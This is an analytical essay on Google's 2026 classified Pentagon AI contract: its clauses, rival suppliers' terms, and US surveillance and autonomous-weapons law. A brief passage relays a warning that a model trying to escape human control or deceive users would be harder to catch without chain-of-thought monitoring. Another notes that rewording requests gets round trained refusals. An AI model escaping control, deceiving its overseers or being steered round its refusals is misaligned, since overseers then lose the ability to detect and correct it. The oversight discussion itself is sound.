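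#### Cleared staff and audits

The signers described the normal arrangement correctly, but Google could have asked for a better one. OpenAI says that staff with security clearances are involved in its own Pentagon work. How much such staff learn depends on what the customer lets them see. A reviewer allowed to read the logs could see a great deal of what users ask, while an engineer who only installs updates sees almost none of it.

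If one request in a hundred crosses a red line, a cleared reviewer who reads 500 random requests a month has an over 99% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>) of finding at least one that does. If only one in ten thousand does, the chance is about 5% (1 − 0.9999<sup>500</sup>). So random checks would soon expose a surveillance programme that relied on Gemini every day, but would probably miss the few requests behind a single unlawful strike. A reviewer could do better by searching the logs for suspicious terms, but would have to know what to look for, and the text of a request may not reveal its purpose. An officer who asks for a list of vehicles that visited an address last week could be planning a rescue or an air strike.

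Whether this partial view would have satisfied the signers depends on whose knowledge they meant by "without our knowledge". A few cleared colleagues could give Google some of that knowledge, but no audit could do much to inform the signers themselves, because the reviewers could not lawfully tell them what they had read. The signers would have had to take the reviewers' word, much as managers were already asking them to trust the leadership, although an independent reviewer who has read the logs deserves more trust than an executive who hasn't.

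#### The power to intervene

Knowing about a harmful use does little good without some power to stop it. Transformer reports that the contract Google signed on the day of the letter gives it no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google might still have some influence through updates, because Hegseth wants the newest models quickly. A supplier that learned of an abuse could withhold its next model, if its contract allowed that. This would not stop an operation already in progress, and after Anthropic's experience any supplier would have to expect the Pentagon to react angrily.

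#### Oversight by somebody else

Turner warns that, whatever the Pentagon's intentions, a model trying to escape human control would be harder to detect in a secure military data centre. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the rough reasoning it writes out before it answers. This takes trained people with access to the text, and Turner expects that such a data centre won't have them by default.

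He hopes that the armed forces will develop the expertise themselves, together with CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, and he does not want Google's engineers to read military secrets. If the armed forces and CAISI developed it, someone competent would be watching Gemini even though Google saw nothing. The signers leave this possibility out because they consider only what Google knows. Inspectors general, courts and congressional committees can also restrain a secret programme without informing the supplier. The signers could fairly answer that those institutions were built to watch officials, and that few of their staff know how to examine a language model.

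### What is a written promise worth?

The organisers dismissed Google's proposed safeguards as technically unenforceable. They cited a Pentagon policy that bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems, AFP reported. The Next Web likewise described "trust us" as the only safeguard on a classified network.

This is too dismissive. Companies routinely rely on promises they can't monitor. Even if Google couldn't read any logs, a clause stating that the Pentagon "shall not" use Gemini for some purpose would give the department's lawyers a reason to say no and a whistleblower a definite breach to report.

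OpenAI's spokesperson defended its contract along these lines, telling NPR that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" while making clear that the company would not accept domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). SiliconANGLE quotes a clause from the revised contract against "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from companies. A lawyer could apply that clause, but the word "deliberate" seems to leave out Americans whose messages an agency collects by accident, and it does not protect people like Liguori, who live abroad and are not American.

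The most useful evidence is the experience of Anthropic, which the technology newsletter Platformer describes as the first leading AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic worked for the Pentagon under two written limits that it could not monitor. The Pentagon spent months trying to get rid of them, which it would have had little reason to do if such limits were worthless. It objected partly to the principle of a supplier setting rules for the military, but officials also seem to have expected the limits to restrict them in practice.

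The same dispute shows that such limits are fragile, since the Pentagon first accepted Anthropic's limits and then demanded their removal. A promise is also less reliable when the party making it has a bad record. Platformer argued that the Pentagon's assurances about obeying the law were not enough, because other parts of the same government were already doing what Amodei had warned about. A binding clause would have lowered the risk of harm, perhaps by a lot, but it could not have given the signers the certainty they asked for.

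### The price of a guarantee

To be certain of avoiding harm, Google would have to turn down every classified job, including apparently harmless ones such as translating manuals, scheduling deliveries of spare parts and looking for flaws in the Pentagon's own software. One could reply that none of these jobs is harmless, since a translated message may lead to an air strike and a delivery of parts may keep a bomber flying.

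But that reply also applies to unclassified work. Staff officers use unclassified systems to plan deliveries too, and with three million people entitled to use GenAI.mil, Google can't guarantee that none of them will do anything terrible with its help. Nor can it guarantee this for the large businesses whose requests it has agreed not to log, or for foreign governments that run Gemini on their own isolated systems. If Google insisted on certainty, it would have to give up far more than classified work, which the signers did not ask it to do.

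The employees could have made a better argument, that classified work is riskier. Mission planning, intelligence analysis and targeting take place largely on classified networks, so an error or abuse there would do the most damage. Secrecy also keeps away the journalists, courts and campaigners who expose abuses elsewhere. These reasons justify treating classified work differently, but the argument then depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and no longer on a guarantee. Google would then also have to count the benefits of the translation and spare-parts work.

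Turner's version of the argument avoids the problem. Google's rewritten AI Principles allow it to go ahead with a project when the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he asks how Google can weigh the two if it can't know which lawful purposes Gemini will serve. He holds Google only to a test it chose, and he doesn't need to assume that it must be certain of anything.

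Google could answer that it can weigh benefits and risks in general terms, as a truck maker does when it sells to an army without asking where each truck will go. It could, but its estimate would depend almost entirely on how far it trusts the customer. Gemini's uses also vary more than a truck's, and may range from translating manuals to profiling suspects.

As a compromise, Google could have supplied separate, narrow models for the harmless tasks, as Turner had proposed for networks that Google could not oversee. This would have kept some of the benefits without giving the Pentagon a general-purpose system. But the Pentagon wanted Gemini itself, and other companies were willing to supply something similar.

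### If rivals supply the same service

OpenAI and xAI had already accepted classified work by the time the employees wrote their letter. 王 lists seven companies besides Google with similar agreements: OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. With so many suppliers, the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused.

Judged only by outcomes, a refusal by Google alone would probably have prevented little harm. It would have made some difference if Gemini was better than its rivals at a dangerous task, or if a second big refusal had persuaded other companies to hold out for limits. It could have made things slightly worse if the Pentagon had given the same work to a less careful supplier. Nobody has good evidence on how likely these possibilities were.

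The signers wrote that they did not want Google to "become associated with" the harms, a concern mostly about complicity. The Maven protesters put it more strongly in 2018: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." On this view, Google should not contribute to a grave wrong even if someone else would do so in its place.

A prison doctor's job might be to certify that prisoners are fit for interrogation in a room she may not enter, where she has reason to suspect torture. Other doctors would sign the certificates if she refused, so her refusal might not spare any prisoner, but most people would understand it and many would think it her duty. If she signed, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that she never saw what happened in the room, because she agreed in advance not to look. Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that "a blindfold does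 not absolve responsibility", and he thinks much the same of Google.

The comparison has limits. The doctor suspects a particular crime, and her signature leads directly to it. A researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning contributes to thousands of uses, most of them innocent, and many other people make decisions before anyone gets hurt. Complicity comes in degrees, but the signers wrote as if any association were too much. The doctor might also treat prisoners whom a worse doctor would neglect, in which case refusing to take part would harm them.

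So the existence of rivals doesn't defeat the complaint about complicity, but it does weaken the letter's claim that the signers had a responsibility to "prevent" the most dangerous uses. A refusal would have kept Google out of those uses, but preventing them required other suppliers to refuse as well, or Congress to pass a law.

### The wrong line, or the only one available

Turner signed the letter, although he would have drawn the line elsewhere. He believed Google could supply the ethical uses without the unethical ones, but by late April nobody in charge had taken up his rules for doing so. He thought refusing all classified work was "better than no line at all".

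The organisers' position may have been close to Turner's. One of them had asked for a refusal only "for now", and in a statement quoted by The Next Web, they promised to keep going until Google "draws clear, enforceable lines". This suggests they could have accepted some classified work if Google had first secured limits it could enforce. They still disagreed with Turner about timing, because he wanted Google to take such limits into the negotiations and they wanted it to stay out until it had them.

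A ban on all classified work also has a practical advantage over Turner's rules because employees can more easily tell whether the company is keeping it. They would probably never learn whether an officer had made an independent judgement before each strike, as Turner's rules required, but when Google signed a classified contract, they read about it in the news the same night.

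## 27 April to 1 May 2026: the contract Google signed and how it defended it

Google's staff learned of the contract from the press, around midnight on the day the company signed it. Over the next four days Google defended the deal without publishing it, and the Pentagon announced that seven other companies had also agreed to put their AI on its classified networks.

### The order of events

Google signed the contract at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to Bloomberg. That was about seven hours after Bloomberg's story about the letter if 4 p.m. was California time, or four hours if it was Washington time.

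Google's standard internal newsletter also went out that Monday. In a note in it, Kent Walker, by now president of global affairs, wrote that Google strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". He did not mention a contract, according to Transformer.

The Information broke the story that night. Reuters' summary, *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (Shah, 2026), is time-stamped 12:07 a.m. on Tuesday. Turner recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he heard about the deal at 11:45 p.m. in a Signal group chat. Other employees shared news stories in their group chats. Google and a Pentagon official confirmed the agreement on Tuesday.

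Some outlets date the deal to Tuesday, when it became public. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, for example, dates the signing to the day after the letter. Bloomberg's account is more precise, and Turner's supports it, since he read about the contract on Monday night.

The letter had very little chance of changing the outcome. By Monday morning the two sides' lawyers had presumably settled the text, and Walker's note suggests that Google was already preparing staff for lawful-use terms. The signers would have had to persuade Pichai to abandon a finished deal within hours. The letter's failure therefore doesn't show what the same 600 people could have achieved in March, when the terms were still under negotiation. But Pichai had other signs of what his staff thought, including February's open letter, so he probably knew that many would object.

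### What outsiders know of the contract

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract's full text. The Information quoted a few clauses and cited one person familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the report. An official in the Pentagon's research and engineering office confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner. The wording on surveillance, weapons and safety filters has less support, although Google did not dispute it in its public statement.

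The Intercept later sued for records of the military's dealings with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described them in September. The lawyers who assessed Google's deal in April and May had only The Information's extracts.

The deal amends an older contract. A spokesperson for Google Public Sector, the unit that sells to government, called it an extension of a November 2025 agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It is unclear how that agreement relates to the contract worth up to $200 million that Kelly (2025) announced for the unit in July 2025. The older contract's terms presumably still apply where the amendment doesn't replace them, so it could contain limits or loopholes that no outside lawyer considered.

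#### "Any lawful government purpose"

The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". This grants what Hegseth demanded in January, and possibly more, since he wrote of "lawful military applications" and a government purpose need not be military. In March, OpenAI obtained an assurance that agencies like the National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon that intercepts communications, would need a separate agreement before using its models. The extracts from Google's contract contain nothing similar.

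Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting "can both be lawful under some circumstances". Whenever American law allows them, the contract's permission covers them unless another clause excludes them.

#### "Should not be used for"

One clause appears to do that. It lists domestic mass surveillance and then autonomous weapons as uses for which the system "is not intended" and "should not be used". The condition "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes directly after the mention of weapons. The weapons part expressly includes target selection, which counts in Google's favour because a language model is far more likely to help draw up a list of targets than to fly a drone.

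Bullock objected to the phrase "should not". Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" or "will not" to create a duty. "'Should not' imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon," he wrote in a post that Transformer quoted. In The Decoder's summary of his view, the phrase signals that such a use would be unwelcome, but the Pentagon could go ahead without breaching the contract.

The choice of verb would matter most if Google discovered an abuse. OpenAI says it could terminate its own contract if the Pentagon violated the terms. If Bullock is right, Google could not claim a violation of this clause and would need other grounds to stop supplying Gemini. A whistleblower would also have no breach of it to report.

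Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, read the condition of "appropriate human oversight" as not necessarily requiring a person to review a target between its identification and the order to fire. A commander might approve an operation's rules in the morning, let a system choose and attack targets all day, and call that oversight. The extracts don't define "appropriate", which probably leaves the Pentagon to apply its own standard.

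The sentence is also ambiguous about whether the words on human oversight qualify only autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance too. If they qualify both, the parties have disapproved only of mass surveillance without human oversight, and an agency could satisfy the clause by having an analyst check Gemini's output. Google's spokesperson used the same word order in public, so the company's statement doesn't show which reading is correct.

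Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, dismissed the clause as "meaningless weasel words to allow for PR spin". It may be slightly more useful than that, because the Pentagon has accepted in writing that the system is not intended for these uses, and an official who opposed such a use could quote the clause in an internal argument. But the Pentagon could still overrule that official without breaking any promise to Google.

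#### No right to control or veto

Google also agreed that it has no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". This clause looks like a response to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. According to Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them when it wanted an exception to a red line.

On its own, the clause concedes little. Amodei had also accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and a supplier can give up any say over operations while ruling out certain uses in advance. The clause covers only lawful decisions, so Google has not agreed to accept illegal ones. But in practice, Google would have to show that an operation it could not see was illegal, probably against the opinion of the Pentagon's lawyers.

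The clause further weakens the already weak wording on surveillance and weapons. If Google's lawyers argued that "should not" was a real prohibition, the Pentagon could reply that a prohibition would give Google control over a lawful decision, which both parties had expressly ruled out. According to The Decoder, this is why legal experts think the safeguards carry no legal weight.

#### The duty to help adjust safety filters

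The contract requires Google to help the government adjust Gemini's safety settings and filters on request. Reuters paraphrased this clause instead of quoting it, so the exact obligation is uncertain.

The Pentagon has a good reason to want looser filters. Google designs its commercial filters for the general public, and a question about how a bomb works might come from somebody dangerous. But an army engineer who has to defuse the bomb needs an answer, and an analyst can't use a model that won't translate violent messages. Anthropic had also loosened its rules for national security customers. Google seems to have started loosening its restrictions well before April. In a February message to colleagues, which he reproduces in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner cited reporting that Google had already "removed some model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work.

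The dispute is over who decides how far to loosen the safeguards. Bullock says the contract "appears to obligate Google to remove any technical safeguards" that stand in the way of a lawful purpose. A duty to help could be weaker than that, since Google might only have to explain the settings or might be free to decline a request it thought dangerous. But nobody has reported that the contract gives Google a right to decline.

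The effect of the adjustments depends on where Gemini's refusals come from. Some come from separate programs that scan requests and answers, which an engineer can relax by changing a setting. Others come from the model's training, and Google would have to retrain Gemini to remove them reliably. The reported phrase, "safety settings and filters", better describes the separate programs, and The Next Web reports that Google is not developing a custom model. The Pentagon may therefore get a Gemini that still refuses some requests, though users can often get round trained refusals by rewording the request.

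Suppose an intelligence unit buys phone-location records for an American city and asks Gemini which residents are likely to join a protest. A filter blocks the request. The unit's lawyers conclude that the analysis is lawful, and the Pentagon asks Google to relax the filter. Google objects that the parties agreed the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon replies that this was not a binding promise and that Google has no veto over a lawful decision. If Bullock's reading is right, Google must then help relax the filter. Google might never even object, because the Pentagon could request the change without saying why.

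### How the terms compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on 28 February and added stronger language on surveillance on 2 March. Anthropic's terms are those the Pentagon had accepted before its dispute with the company.

| Supplier | Binding limits on the disputed uses | Control of safety filters | Supplier's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic trained the model but could not alter it after deployment | No access to deployed models |
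| OpenAI, as amended | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans; no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances |
| Google, from the published extracts | None; the uses "should not" occur | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Google has not said |

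Anthropic had the firmest written limits, prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare even where the law would have allowed it. OpenAI's weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon changed its policy to require less human control, the clause might no longer restrict much.

OpenAI says this cannot happen, because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published passages only partly support this. They specify the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the phrase about law, regulation and policy has no date. OpenAI also says that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. That is a serious obstacle to a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets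 for weapons that other software controls.

OpenAI's surveillance clause is stronger. Under it, the Pentagon "shall not" intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data that the government buys. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have won some kind of contractual guarantee against certain forms of mass surveillance, and that Google's deal lacked "even that". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

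OpenAI claims that its terms protect the red lines better than Anthropic's did, because Anthropic relied mainly on a usage policy while OpenAI runs its own checks and has staff on hand. The claim has some merit. Anthropic had a clear prohibition but no way to see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. OpenAI accepted looser prohibitions but, if its account is accurate, kept more ways to enforce them. The extracts from Google's contract contain neither a firm prohibition nor a means of enforcement.

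Google's weak terms are surprising, because OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms OpenAI got to every AI company. The Pentagon had also shown in early March that it would write "shall not" into a contract when a supplier pressed for it. Google signed eight weeks later, after reportedly proposing limits on both disputed uses. Either the Pentagon refused Google the terms it had given OpenAI, or Google did not insist on them.

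Both explanations are plausible. OpenAI negotiated just as the Pentagon was losing Anthropic and needed a replacement, whereas by April the Pentagon had two other suppliers and could be stricter. Google had also seen what happened to Anthropic when it held out. Nolan notes that Google could argue that refusing the Pentagon's language carried significant legal and business risks. Google had an unusually close view of those risks because it was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

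### Google's defence

#### The public statement

Google's spokesperson said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of AI labs, technology firms and cloud companies that support national security. In the Washington Examiner's version of the statement, the spokesperson called API access to commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", a responsible approach. The spokesperson also said Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

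Turner, who thought the talk of API access was misleading, also objected to the phrase "industry-standard". He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the terms had become standard "thanks in part to Google". This is a fair reply because, although xAI and OpenAI had accepted lawful-use terms first, each new signature made the terms look more normal, and Google was by far the largest of the three companies. The terms also weren't uniform, since OpenAI had kept control of its safety filters.

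The appeal to consensus has some basis. Pentagon officials say they don't want to carry out mass surveillance of Americans or build fully autonomous weapons, according to the Washington Examiner. But the Pentagon has not ruled out such weapons, The Decoder reports, and its 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a new Defence Autonomous Warfare Group. The consensus excludes rather little, since most of that money could go to weapons with some human oversight, which would be consistent with Google's statement.

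If both sides agreed about the two uses, a binding clause should have been easy to write. The Pentagon accepted a rule from OpenAI in March, which makes its usual answer, that it objects to suppliers making any rules for the military, less convincing.

Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* says that Google and OpenAI both claim the same red lines. A company can sincerely hold a red line and still sign a contract that doesn't enforce it. The employees could not see how the Pentagon used Gemini, so the contract was their only protection.

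#### Walker's memo

On Tuesday, Walker sent staff a memo defending military work. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) reports that Walker did not directly confirm that the contract existed. He wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments" since its early days. He also argued that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (Financial Times, quoted in The Verge Today, *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

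Employees who joined Google after it gave up Project Maven had good reason to believe that its defence work had limits, though Walker was right that the company had a long record of such work.

Walker's argument about democracies is a reason to work with elected governments, but it doesn't establish what terms Google should accept. Turner grants, for the sake of argument, that authoritarian states will win unless the United States adopts autonomous weapons, but says it still doesn't follow that Google should give the Pentagon whatever it demands. Google could supply the uses it considered ethical and refuse the rest. Walker's argument is stronger against the employees who wrote to Pichai, because they wanted Google to refuse all classified work, including tasks that would help a democracy defend itself without harming anyone unjustly.

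The memo did little to answer complaints about secrecy. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the deal felt as if it was done "in the dark". Pichai and Dean made no public comment on Tuesday, though both posted messages celebrating the 20th anniversary of Google Translate, Transformer noted. Google isn't allowed to discuss secret operations, but secrecy rules can't explain why Walker avoided confirming the contract to his own staff, because a spokesperson told Bloomberg on the same day that Google had amended its Pentagon contract.

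#### Hassabis and the unchanged principles

Hassabis made his best-known defence, that "nothing's changed about our principles", in his interview with Perrigo a year before Google signed the contract. He also offered a test, that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Critics of the contract have since attacked both the claim and the test.

In the same interview he distinguished AI that had become a commodity from "bespoke" work, which Google would do for a particular customer and only in the fields where it was strongest. The 2026 contract gives the Pentagon Google's ordinary commercial models, so Hassabis could approve it without contradicting himself. But his distinction concerns what Google builds and doesn't limit what a customer does with a general-purpose model.

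In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner objects that weighing costs and benefits isn't a principle. He argues that a principle has to be settled beforehand, or people will find reasons to make exceptions in hard cases, and that nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it". On his last day, in June, he pointed out in an internal channel that Hassabis had announced the removal of the bans on weapons and surveillance and then said that nothing had changed. Many colleagues replied that they were disappointed.

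Weighing benefits against risks can be a little stricter than this suggests. Hospitals do it before they approve a drug trial, but they read a protocol that describes exactly what the doctors will do. A committee examining the Pentagon contract would have had no such description.

Turner also judges Hassabis by the results of his choice to rely on trust and having a say in decisions. In Turner's view, the contract was the clearest test there would ever be of that influence, which produced no binding limit. He allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and outsiders can't rule that out. But the reported terms already let the Pentagon do whatever the law allows, which leaves limited room for anything much worse.

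### The drone contest Google left

Google's internal review had recently been an obstacle to another military project, the company's entry in the Pentagon's $100 million prize contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. A commander would say a word such as "left", and software would turn it into digital instructions for the drones.

Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February, a few weeks after submitting it. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) revealed the withdrawal on 28 April, the day after Google signed the classified contract. The official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but the ethics review appears in records Bloomberg saw. A spokesperson later said Google wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's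 Next-Gen Drone Swarms*.

The records don't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, but Google had just advanced to the next stage, so a sudden shortage of staff is a weak explanation. Turner accepts that Google has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes, on some projects". The review also seems to have come late, since Google had already submitted its proposal.

The Next Web concludes that Google distinguishes between selling general-purpose AI and building particular weapons. That fits both decisions and Hassabis's remarks about bespoke work. A reviewer can easily see what a drone-swarm controller is for, but has much less to object to in Gemini because it has no single purpose, even if some of its eventual uses are worse.

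The distinction could fail in practice, because under the April contract the Pentagon or one of its contractors might use Gemini to turn spoken orders into drone commands, the job Google had declined to do. Google would then have supplied an important part of the finished system without building the system itself. Nobody has reported such a use, and Google has not said whether its ethics reviewers examined the classified contract.

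Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic submitted a proposal to the same contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over its red lines. So Anthropic was willing to help people command drones but wanted binding limits on what its models did. Google avoided the drone project but then accepted a contract with no such limits, as far as outsiders know. Anthropic's approach depends on the customer keeping its word. Google's approach keeps its own engineers away from obvious weapons work but gives less protection to the people its AI is used against.

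### Eight suppliers

On Friday 1 May the Pentagon announced its agreements with Google and six other companies, and it added Oracle as the eighth supplier a few hours later.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies in the announcement already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much, if anything, it was paying.

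Michael explained the purpose on CNBC. He said the Pentagon had learned that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and complained that this partner, plainly Anthropic, had been unwilling to cooperate on the Pentagon's terms. With several suppliers, the Pentagon could lose any one of them without much disruption, and each had less power to insist on conditions.

The list also strengthened Google's claim to be one member of a broad consortium. But the eight companies don't all sell the same thing. Michael distinguished makers of proprietary models from suppliers of open-source AI and from infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Google was one of only a few on the list with a leading model of its own, so it probably had more bargaining power than being one of eight companies would suggest.

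Despite Anthropic's absence, the Pentagon was still using the company's models while the court cases continued, Axios reported that week. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet on public sale, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work. Trump had said in April that a deal with Anthropic was still "possible".

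## May to December 2026: what the law allows and what Congress has done

Google's contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose", and its wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons is probably not binding. The law is therefore the main limit on what the Pentagon may do with the model. American law restricts wiretapping quite tightly, but it barely restricts the analysis of data an agency has bought, and it does not ban lethal autonomous weapons. Several members of Congress tried to add limits in 2026, but none of their proposals seems to have become law by early December.

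### What "lawful" covers

The Pentagon needs only some general authority for a task and no rule against the method, so it can use AI without a law that mentions it. The Pentagon's internal policies may not count as law for this purpose. OpenAI's clause on weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", but the known extracts from Google's contract mention only lawfulness. If the Pentagon broke one of its own directives without breaking a statute, Google might have no grounds for complaint.

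In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, writes that a supplier who disagrees with the Pentagon's lawyers about whether a use is lawful can usually dispute it only after it has happened. She adds that a ruling may take months or years, and that the usual remedy is money.

Government lawyers can be wrong for years about what the law allows. From 2006 the National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it. For most of that time, officials could have sincerely assured an AI supplier that the work was lawful.

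The contract's dependence on the law also has an advantage for its critics. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply at once to every contract that allows any lawful use, and Google would not have to negotiate anything.

### Three limits on surveillance

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a judge's warrant for a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people mostly lose this protection for records they share with a business, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of location records for a robbery suspect's phone with a court order that required less evidence than a warrant, and the court ruled five to four that they had needed a warrant. But Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow and wrote that it did not consider collection methods involving national security.

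Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after investigations revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights and anti-war activists. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, an agency must normally convince a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, added in 2008, let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each person. This collection inevitably picks up some Americans' messages too. The act limits how agencies keep and search this material, but Congress wrote most of those limits before an AI model could summarise everything an agency holds.

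The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection of phone records. An agency that demands records under the powers the act covers must name something specific, such as a person or a phone number.

### Buying the data instead

These laws mainly restrict what the government intercepts or forces companies to hand over. They place far fewer limits on records that a company sells willingly. Many phone apps collect their users' locations and pass them to data brokers, who resell them to advertisers, investors and government agencies. A 1986 law stops phone companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it generally does not cover a broker who got similar records from a weather app.

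The Pentagon has relied on this gap. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone-location data and did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for such purchases. That reading is open to challenge, because a year of someone's movements is just as revealing whether an agency demands the data or buys it, but *Carpenter* concerned data the government had demanded. In 2024 the House passed a bill that would have required a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

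Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to Hegseth in July that the Pentagon "regularly acquires vast commercial datasets" that include Americans' personal data. She called this incidental collection, a term that more often refers to picking up Americans' messages while spying on foreigners. The two practices raise similar privacy concerns, but FISA has rules for handling the intercepted messages and largely does not regulate the purchases.

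Location data used to be hard to exploit on a large scale. An analyst could follow a few phones through a city, but not work out the habits of everyone who lived there. Specialised software had already made large-scale analysis somewhat easier. A general-purpose model makes it easier still, because an analyst who can't program can ask for the result in ordinary English and have the model combine location records with other files.

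### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, says this standard requires people to take part in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it or approve each attack. For example, a commander could study a valley, decide that only enemy vehicles are in it, and release drones that hunt those vehicles for an hour on their own. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the type of warfare.

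A defence official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is inaccurate in the Pentagon's own vocabulary, in which a "human in the loop" selects the targets. The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets themselves.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use in the field. The directive exempts some systems that work under an operator's supervision, including those that fire at objects such as incoming missiles to defend bases and crewed vessels against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

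No statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, but Congress requires the Pentagon to report on them. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and send them a yearly report until the end of 2029. Since the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon has also had to notify the committees of waivers. These requirements give Congress a chance to object, but the Pentagon can still loosen its policy without a congressional vote.

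On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The deadline fell in early September. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

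The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems", so it probably would not cover Gemini if the model recommended targets from a data centre, even if officers followed nearly all its recommendations. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The part of the process where language models are most useful would then be subject to the same kind of review as the drone.

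### One request, from purchase to wiretap

Suppose a military intelligence unit fears an attack on a naval base in an American port. A broker sells it a year of location records for 400,000 phones in the area. The records identify each phone by a number and don't name its owner. An analyst asks Gemini, on a classified network, to rank the owners by how likely they are to threaten the base. Gemini cannot read billions of records directly, but it can write a program that scores each phone, perhaps by how often it stays near the fence, and then study the records of the phones with the highest scores.

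No judge has to approve the purchase if the Pentagon's reading of *Carpenter* is right. The manual for the Pentagon's intelligence units treats information that the public can buy as publicly available, and protecting a base is a permitted reason to collect it. Because the data covers so many Americans, a senior official may have to approve the collection. That official could stop the project, but no outsider would be involved.

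The unit then does not need a court's permission to rank the people in data it already holds, but two rules limit what the analyst may ask. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts government records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and the manual forbids collecting information on Americans solely to monitor such activity. A request for everyone who attended an anti-war meeting would probably break both rules, but a request about threats to the base probably would not, even if Gemini's program gave extra points to phones that had been at the meeting, which the analyst might never notice.

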